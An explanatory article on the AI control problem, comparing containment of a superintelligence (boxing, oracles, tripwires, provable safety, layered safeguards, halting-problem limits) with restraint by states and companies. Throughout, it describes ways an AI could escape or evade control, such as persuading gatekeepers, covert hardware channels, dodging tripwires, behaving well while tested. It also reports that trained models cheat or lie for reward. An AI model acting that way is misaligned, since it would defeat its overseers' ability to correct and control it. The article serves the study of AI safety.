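# Containing superintelligence or restraining the powers that would build it

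## What are the two framings of the control problem?

The control problem is how to ensure that an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people does not act against their interests. It is hardest for superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such systems remain hypothetical, and according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* there is no agreed technical threshold for recognising one. People who take the problem seriously give two answers. Some would build superintelligence and control it by technical means, while others want the states and companies able to build it to hold back.

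The fear behind both answers is that a machine could do harm without malice. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) presents an explanation by the researcher Daniel Dewey, which starts from the fact that many tasks go better with more resources. A system that is very good at its task and at acquiring resources could take those that people wanted to use for something else. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and which turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. Dewey treated the use of such systems by oppressive governments as a separate risk.

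### Bostrom's division

Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do. It includes boxing (cutting the system off from the world except through narrow channels), stunting (withholding computing power or information), tripwires (automatic tests that shut the system down if it behaves suspiciously) and incentives (making it in the system's interest to cooperate). Motivation selection shapes the system's aims. A developer might specify rules or goals directly, restrict the system to modest ambitions, have it work out what people would want on reflection, or start from a mind with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent.

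Containment, also known as boxing or confinement, is a form of capability control that limits from outside what an AI can reach or do, whatever its aims. Alignment is a form of motivation selection. It means giving an AI aims that its makers or humanity would endorse, so that nobody has to restrain it by force. Because containment assumes nothing about the AI's aims, its restrictions have to work every time. Alignment allows the system much more freedom, but its makers have to be right about its aims, and a system with other aims has a reason to behave well while they are testing it. Bostrom thought capability control was at best a temporary help, useful while developers worked on motivation selection.

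Neither heading covers restraint, in which states or developers deliberately slow, limit or stop the development of more capable AI. Restraint becomes coordination when several rivals each hold back because they expect the others to do the same.

### Two questions about different agents

In the containment framing, the problem is whether people can confine a machine. The opponent, if there is one, is the system itself, and the useful knowledge comes from computer security and experiments on AI models. The restraint framing is about whether governments and companies can control themselves and one another. That problem can arise before the machine exists, and the useful knowledge is about rivalry, treaties and inspection.

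Bostrom similarly distinguished two agency problems. The first is between the sponsors of an AI project and the developers they hire, which ordinary management can handle. The second is between the project and the system it creates, and he used the name "control problem" only for this one. People who favour restraint have in effect widened the term, because they think humans are, for now, the agents who most need controlling.

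The case for building superintelligence with safeguards is roughly that it could bring enormous benefits in medicine, energy and science. Supporters add that one of the several groups trying to build it will probably succeed, so it had better be a careful one, and that safeguards can improve along with the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to this position in a post of 5 November 2026, which ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that faster progress makes the risk grow faster. His remedies were outside evaluators with deep access to the company and new steps to strengthen safety and security "as AI keeps improving quickly".

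Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote later that month that Meta had "rigorous processes" to make each step safe. But ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also reports his view that controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible, which is about as bleak a judgement on containment as any opponent has offered. The developers defend a plan to keep safeguards up to date with each new model and make enough progress on alignment before those safeguards fail, which is more modest than containing a superintelligence permanently.

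The case for restraint starts from the claim that nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, and that a failure might leave no chance to try again. By contrast, the people who would build one are few and need conspicuous quantities of specialised hardware, and laws and treaties can restrain them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the government to negotiate a deal with China. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement against the pursuit of AI that can build itself, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

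Many people hold some of both views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down while his company went on building. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, combines the views in a more considered way. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. On this view, restraint gives developers time for the technical work. Containment also protects the public only if every capable developer practises it, because one company's safeguards don't contain another company's system.

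### Where the two questions came from

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. In a BBC talk the same year he mentioned a crude form of containment, turning off the power at strategic moments, though he took little comfort from it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could outstrip people. An "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also identified the control problem when he added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

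Good's mechanism, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that do the same in turn, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. His older phrase, "intelligence explosion", is still in use. In September 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers about an intelligence explosion.

Doubts about confinement also predate Bostrom, who gave it a supporting role. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and over a few years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned the idea into a game in 2002. He played the AI in typed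 conversations and talked volunteer gatekeepers into letting him out.

The question about governments comes from the history of nuclear weapons. From 1945, people worried that states would build atomic bombs because they feared that other states would, not that the bombs would form plans of their own. Comparing AI with the bomb raises the same worry about states. Elon Musk made the comparison in August 2014, after reading Bostrom, when he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. People now use the analogy on both sides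 of the debate. Those who say that America cannot let China build superintelligence first are reasoning as the nuclear powers did, and their critics answer that this reasoning starts arms races, as Common Dreams reported.

### Why the dispute is no longer remote

In 2015, Dewey thought superintelligence quite unlikely within the next few decades, and the argument could proceed slowly. Two developments in November 2026 made the argument urgent for many of the people involved.

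One was a study of how far AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about eleven weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express quoted this, the report's central figure, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train a model) was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI.

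This is good evidence that something has sped up, but weaker evidence about how much it matters. The scores measure well-specified tasks, and KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR itself warned the acceleration might not extend beyond them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. If progress has only doubled, either they overestimate how much AI helps them or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run, limit progress. People are still part of the loop that Good described. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts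 of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The other development came in mid-November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This was the problem Bostrom had given his imaginary machine. Reports of the result conflict. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. Outlook India called the hypothesis unsolved and reported a lesser result, in which an unreleased Claude model raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treated the hypothesis as proved and wrote that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A valid Lean proof would leave little room for dispute once mathematicians had confirmed that its formal statement matches the hypothesis.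 Even the lesser result is research mathematics, whereas two years earlier, as Wang pointed out, the news had been that OpenAI's o3 model could solve some of the hardest questions in a high school competition.

How far all this is from superintelligence depends largely on which milestone a forecaster uses. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By November, the group had moved on to two harder milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI beats leading human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The blogger Zvi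 Mowshowitz, who uses the same terms, thought the group was right about the direction but too confident about the date in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey, 2015, in Conn | AI far beyond humans in most domains | At least a few decades away |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters) |
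| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, physicist, in Common Dreams | Superintelligence | "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" |

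The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's report, and small differences in how it is interpreted move the date a long way. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI and concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives the same figure.) With this estimate, their main model gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while a simple extrapolation of staff-reported productivity gave mid-2028. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. So large a surprise is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to distrust the model now used to interpret it.

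Christiano warns that AI systems might try to overthrow a government, and succeed, as early as 2027. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), called an overthrow within six months an outlier view. It reported a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. A few years is still a short time to negotiate a treaty, or to solve a research problem that has been open since Good's time.

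### What alignment would change

Solving alignment would ease both problems. A system that shared its makers' aims would not try to escape, so weaker containment would be enough. Restraint would also be less urgent, because a rival's project would no longer risk an accident that kills everyone. Some of the political problem would remain, because alignment can mean alignment with a system's makers. Neighbouring countries may be terrified of a superintelligence that faithfully serves one government, even if that government considers it under control.

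The dispute is about what to do while alignment is unsolved. Christiano says that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He does not think any of the proposed fixes can be counted on yet. The two sides disagree about what alignment research needs most. Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers have to study the most advanced models, which means somebody must build them first. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrives in 2027, and thinks researchers need more time.

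## How might a superintelligence be contained?

Until researchers can vouch for a system's aims, its developers have to rely on limiting what it can do. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on the confinement problem, which is how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak information. A superintelligence makes this harder because it may understand computer security better than the people trying to confine it.

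### Isolation

The simplest barrier is physical. Developers run the system on a machine that has no network connection, controls no equipment and has as few inputs and outputs as possible. This stops the system from escaping in obvious ways, such as by copying itself to other computers. But developers may not know about every channel out of the machine, because ordinary hardware has some that nobody intended. Security researchers have written programs that send data out of disconnected computers by changing the speed of a fan or the temperature of a processor. Engineers can remove many software flaws by proving mathematically that the design of the containment system meets its specification, but the superintelligence could still manipulate the person who reads its output.

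In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers examined a more thorough kind of isolation, in which developers would create AI inside a simulated world. The AI could act freely there without acting on the real world, and the developers would watch it, perhaps through several generations of self-improvement, before deciding whether to let it out. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" ("singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion) and concluded that it was unattainable. A system with no effect on people is useless to them, and observing the simulation lets some information out. A system that knew about its observers could also try to persuade them to release it, for example by describing the diseases it would cure.

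Chalmers added that developers would have to stop information from leaking in. A system could learn how its watchers think by reading human texts, and it might infer something about them even from quirks in the world they had designed. Developers of today's leading models break this rule from the start by training them on enormous quantities of human writing. Isolating such a model afterwards limits what it can do, but it has already learned about people.

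Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world would almost certainly succeed. He still favoured virtual worlds for the first systems at or somewhat above human level, because people could at least study them for a while before giving them any control. The simulation would use a lot of computing power, though this would also slow any self-improvement inside it. He also thought that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious, and suggested slowing it down instead.

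### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling one and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. An oracle can't act directly, because a person has to read each answer and decide what to do about it. This protection depends on people recognising harmful answers. An oracle with a hidden agenda could give advice that served that agenda while being useful in every way its readers knew how to check.

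Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This would catch many errors that only one oracle makes, but it would be less effective against a flaw they all acquired from the same training method.

A modest job also doesn't guarantee modest aims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 2019 that an oracle would have a reason to escape, because outside it could get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people asked it. He nevertheless wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers, not general-purpose agents.

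The restriction is also easy to undo. Bostrom observed that a system able to answer any question in ordinary language would probably understand human intentions too, so an oracle already has most of what a general agent needs. Someone only has to keep asking it what to do next and connect its answers to software that carries them out. Developers have turned chatbots into agents in much this way, and customers pay to use them.

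### Limits on hardware and data

Developers can also try to keep a system from becoming dangerous by restricting its computing power or the information it receives. A system with fewer chips can do less computation in an hour, and one given no information about virology will have more trouble designing a virus. If developers hide how they calculate a system's reward, the system will have more trouble cheating the calculation.

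These limits assume that people know roughly where the danger begins and that the restricted resource determines that point. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, a fixed hardware limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computation after three years. Withholding data has a similar weakness, because a capable system may infer the missing facts from the ones it has.

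A more attractive variant is to build systems that are superhuman in only one field. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, calls his version "humanist superintelligence". NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* cites the company's medical system, which got 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases right, against roughly 20% for doctors. The score is impressive but poor evidence that narrow systems will be enough, because Microsoft achieved it by coordinating general-purpose language models. Chalmers thought limited systems were a useful first step but not a stable long-term solution, since somebody would eventually build unlimited ones.

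Developers could instead raise the limit in stages. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* on 30 November that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase. The plan needs a reliable measure of a system's capability, but a system with reason to seek the next increase or avoid attention would also have reason to distort the measurement.

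### Shutdown triggers

A tripwire that shuts the system down when it tries to reach the internet, for example, reacts faster than a human guard. While a guard deliberated for ten minutes, Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would have the equivalent of nineteen years to think.

A tripwire helps only if a warning sign comes before the harm and the system cannot avoid or disable the test. A system that knows what sets off the alarm can avoid setting it off. If developers respond to every alarm by retraining the system until the alarms stop, they may unintentionally teach it to avoid the test without changing its aims.

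False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If a trigger goes off wrongly in one task out of a thousand, a system that does 10,000 tasks a day will stop about ten times daily for no good reason, and its operators will soon want a less sensitive trigger. Even a justified alarm may not stop the whole system, because modern systems often run on many machines in different places. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up two AI safety laws. That work might include developing a "kill switch".

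Almost any goal also gives a system some reason to stay switched on, since a system that is off cannot pursue it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a broad class of learning agents can become indifferent to interruption. Their method keeps interruptions out of what the agent learns, so that it goes on valuing its actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it. But an agent that is indifferent to being switched off also has no reason to keep the switch working, and it might break the switch by accident while doing something else.

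### Proofs of safety

All the methods so far could have a weakness that their designers overlooked. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using mathematics to rule out such weaknesses. They argued that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan begins with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. An AI may write the program and the proof, but people must never let it write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to physical equipment through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware permits an action only after checking that it meets set conditions.

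They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the group would have to get past four safeguards. The processors would not run uncertified AI programs, the design software would not produce a sequence without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proof.

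The proof checker can be very small. Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, has a checker that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. When searching for a proof, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, though breaking the problem up greatly reduces it. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves, the number of candidates falls from 2^(2n) to 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion.

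Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a program needs, specifying the requirements it must meet, writing it, and proving that it complies. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest. People had done both for whole operating systems, such as the seL4 microkernel, but only with "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over these two tasks, and could cite an AI that had proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems, up from 56.5% two years earlier. The trend since then has supported their expectation, as does Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, though that work is disputed.

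The specification is harder to automate, because it has to express what people want. Some useful specifications are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. "Don't drive humanity extinct" is harder to write. With the DNA synthesiser, for example, a programmer can specify that it must never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Compliance with that rule can be proved today, mostly by comparing strings, but the rule would not stop a new virus. A rule against making anything that would harm people requires a mathematical account of human biology, which nobody has.

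A proof also holds only for the model of the world it assumes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Errors in the model of the hardware seem likelier to matter. The chip that checks the proofs may not behave as its designers predict when somebody heats it or interferes with its power supply. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they admit that attackers could disable it by triggering the erasure.

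Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, would run on this hardware, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. They hope to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, either by having the network explain itself or by having another AI examine it. They concede that an AI may need to be about as capable as a person before it can explain itself, which could be too late.

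They call their approach the only path to controllable AI, but the argument for that claim is weaker than the proposal. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may well find that way. The first step is sound within the formal model. But a proof may exist and be far too long for anyone to find, and a violation may be just as hard to find. A single kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2,400 possible states, so neither people nor a superintelligence could search them all.

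In 2024 a larger group, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more general framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can bound the probability of harm, which is a more realistic target than certainty. Much of the difficulty remains in building a good model of the world, which looks achievable for a chip factory or a power grid but not for a society advised by a superintelligence.

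### The best case for containment

The case for containment does not require that every possible superintelligence be containable, because designers choose which system to build. They can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. This would exclude many harmless programs, but it would not require a procedure that correctly judges all possible programs, which a theorem shows is impossible. Designers can also choose a system that is easier to contain, one that works in a narrow field and keeps no memory between questions.

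Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote a formal proof, or to follow its reasoning. A mathematician reads the statement of the theorem, and software checks the proof as reliably for a superhuman proof as for a student's. If developers confined a superintelligence to supplying proofs of statements that people had chosen, they could get a great deal from it while trusting it very little. Much of engineering is somewhat similar, since testing a bridge design in software is easier than inventing one.

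Confinement may also need to last only a short time. If a barrier has a 1% chance of failing in any month, the total risk is about 6% over six months and about 70% over ten years. If a developer used a contained system to work on alignment for six months and then switched it off, the risk would be far higher than aviation would accept, but much lower than the risk of relying on the barrier permanently.

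The weak point is the alignment method the system would produce in those six months. Such a method can't be checked like a theorem, and people disagree about what would show that one works. They might end up with a proposal from a system they do not trust, for a problem they could not solve themselves, and no automated checker to verify it. Containment is most useful when people can say in advance what counts as a correct answer, and alignment researchers have so far spent much of their effort struggling to do that.

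### Safety and usefulness

An oracle that gives useful answers is harder to contain, and information theory can quantify this. One yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Twenty such answers carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million (2^20) possible messages. A protein is a chain of units, each one of 20 amino acids, so each position carries about 4.3 bits (log2 20), and a design for a protein 300 units long carries about 1,300 bits.

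| Output | Information | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 bit | 2 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 20 bits | About a million |
| English sentence of 100 letters, at Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit a letter | About 100 bits | About 10^30 |
| Protein design, 300 units | About 1,300 bits | About 10^390 |
| Program of one megabyte | Up to 8 million bits | Up to about 10^2,400,000 |

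If the system can answer with only a single bit, people can decide beforehand what they will do in either case, and the system then chooses between two plans they have already approved. Twenty bits would mean approving a million plans. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person more than 500 years, working 2,000 hours a year. If the answer is a protein design, nobody can examine the alternatives in advance, so people have to inspect the design they receive.

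If a superintelligence designs a protein, people can make it in a laboratory and test whether it works. But many different sequences might work, and the system would choose among them. Even if only one sequence in 2^200 worked, the system would still have about 1,100 bits of freedom in its choice, more than enough to include a second effect that nobody thought to test for. People could remove this freedom by demanding the first working sequence in alphabetical order, but then they would have to check that no earlier sequence worked, which is as hard as the original search.

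The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A very long formal proof is safe to accept if people use it only to establish the theorem, but a single "yes" can be disastrous if the question was whether to connect the system to the internet. The arithmetic does show how soon there are too many possible answers for people to approve every one. The cures, machines and software that people want from a superintelligence are all far beyond that point.

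### Adding up the layers

Since every barrier has weaknesses, developers would use several. In theory, this makes containment much more reliable. If each of three barriers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

That calculation depends almost entirely on the barriers failing independently. If the same cause lies behind every failure, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third barriers add nothing. Partial independence is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that a common cause defeats all three barriers 2% of the time, and that the rest of each barrier's 10% failure rate is independent. The joint failure rate is then about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected under full independence. A fourth barrier of the same kind would lower it only to about 2.00%.

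In ordinary accidents, a common cause can disable several safeguards at once, as when a flood knocks out a pump and its backup. Unlike a flood, an intelligent system can look for a weakness that the safeguards share. It could manipulate the one person who has authority over every safeguard, or attack the computer that runs all the monitoring software. It could also behave well until its operators relaxed every safeguard. People also create common causes for convenience. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the story that for 15 years the code preventing unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

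The risk of escape also grows with repeated attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, a system has an even chance of escaping within about 700 attempts, and at 2.05% within about 34. An AI running as thousands of copies might make that many attempts in an afternoon, unless the first failed attempt alerts somebody. A tripwire is most valuable here because it can limit the number of attempts, even if it is mediocre at stopping any one of them.

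Designers can make the layers less likely to fail in the same way by using different hardware, methods and staff for each. AI companies already combine several kinds of safeguard. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview with the AI safety researcher, the major companies train models to have good dispositions, use increasingly capable models to help supervise their successors, and monitor and control any remaining bad behaviour. Irving thinks the mixture could work, but all the evidence comes from models that are still subhuman in some respects. A 10% failure rate against those models therefore doesn't establish the failure rate against a superintelligence, and estimates of how independent the layers are have the same limitation.

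### Which should come first?

Suleyman thinks the industry has its priorities in the wrong order. The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is* summarised his view that containment must come before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X on 7 January 2026. He said alignment without enforceable limits amounted to "asking nicely".

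Bostrom ranked them the other way round, treating containment as a supplement to alignment. They are partly talking about different things, since Suleyman's claim is about which work should come first and Bostrom's is about what people can ultimately rely on. A developer could insist on working barriers before testing any new system and, without contradiction, expect those barriers to fail against a superintelligence with hostile aims.

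Suleyman does not seem confident that containment would hold. In his Microsoft AI essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he wrote that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every company and government would have to take part. He had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how this could be done. He has called an autonomous, self-improving superintelligence "the anti-goal". Taken seriously, his demand that containment come first is more a reason not to build such a system than a plan for containing one.

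## Is containment mathematically impossible?

Some researchers argue that a theorem of computer science makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence. The theorem is sound and follows in a few lines from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. The dispute is over whether containing an AI requires doing what the theorem proves impossible.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Reading a program is often enough to tell which it will do, but consider this one:

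```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops only if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle uses a similar example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) and notes that no exception is known below 4 × 10^18. But nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it may not settle the question, since a program that hasn't stopped yet may still stop later.

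Turing asked whether one procedure could determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Halts could always do this correctly. We could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of its answer. If Halts returns "it stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if Halts returns "it runs for ever", Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Computer scientists therefore call this question, the halting problem, undecidable. Every candidate for Halts fails on some program, but this doesn't mean that the behaviour of any particular program is unknowable.

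In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose you had a procedure that could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "cat". You could take any program, silence its output, and add a final line that prints "cat". The new program would print "cat" exactly when the old one stops, so your procedure would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a computer can check.

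### The proof about superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; revised version published in a journal in 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. Its proof starts with two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE.

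Suppose somebody has written a version of Harm that always finishes and is always right. Now take any program T and any input I, and build this:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is some explicit harmful action that takes a finite time. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anybody itself. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T finishes, so it harms people if T stops on I and is harmless if T runs forever. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. If T were the Goldbach program, the answer would settle the conjecture. Since T can be any program and I any input, Harm would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Control can't exist either, because checking whether it blocked a program would reveal Harm's answer.

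The proof so far does not involve intelligence. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, that its input (the state of the world) may include any input such a program could take, and that it has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses "containment" in an unusual sense. It defines a machine as containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. Cutting off all of a computer's connections requires no such prediction. The 2021 version begins by supposing that people can confine a superintelligence perfectly, and asks whether they could then establish that it was safe to release. This version also claims less than the preprint.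 Its abstract says that "total containment" is impossible, where the preprint had only "containment", and a new passage accepts approximate solutions with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

### The reply from Cambridge

The journal version attracted a lot of press coverage, much of it presenting the paper as a refutation of AI safety research. In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

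This answers the first half of the proof, but it isn't enough for the second. A single program can still be unpredictable if its job is to run other programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe a very simple agent of this kind. It has a computer run whatever program it receives and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Engineers can understand the agent's code completely and still have no general way to tell which inputs will make it do harm, because that depends on whether the program it receives stops.

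CSER had anticipated this difficulty. Its more important argument is that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Real problems are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines that were likely to finish and to help. CSER adds that people can also carry out any computation with pencil and paper, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle for that reason.

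Commercial developers have mostly done the opposite. As Franco and Gershenson observe, a typical agent joins a language model to a general-purpose computer, on which it can write and run code. Limiting the agent to a list of approved tools does not help if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, because dangerous code can be passed to it as data. By CSER's argument, developers could design agents to which the theorem does not apply, but they would have to give up or restrict one of the features that make agents useful.

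### Would a checkable system be too limited?

Alfonseca and colleagues answered the proposal to restrict the programs by arguing that engineers already prove some software correct, for example in train scheduling, but only for highly restricted classes of programs. They expected a superintelligence to be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. They thought this unavoidable if it was to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

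The point about language is weak, because people write predictable programs in general-purpose languages every day. Even Roman Yampolskiy, whose *On Controllability of AI* is among the most pessimistic surveys of the subject, accepts that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully verifiable.

Useful work also doesn't require unlimited running time. A program that designs a vaccine has to finish before anybody can use the design, so a limit of one year would exclude only designs that took longer. A fixed limit removes the halting problem, because a checker can run the program in isolation until the time is up. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI that always stops. A basic neural network already does, since it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. Developers make an agent by running the network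 in a loop, which removes the guarantee that it will stop, but a cap on the number of steps restores it.

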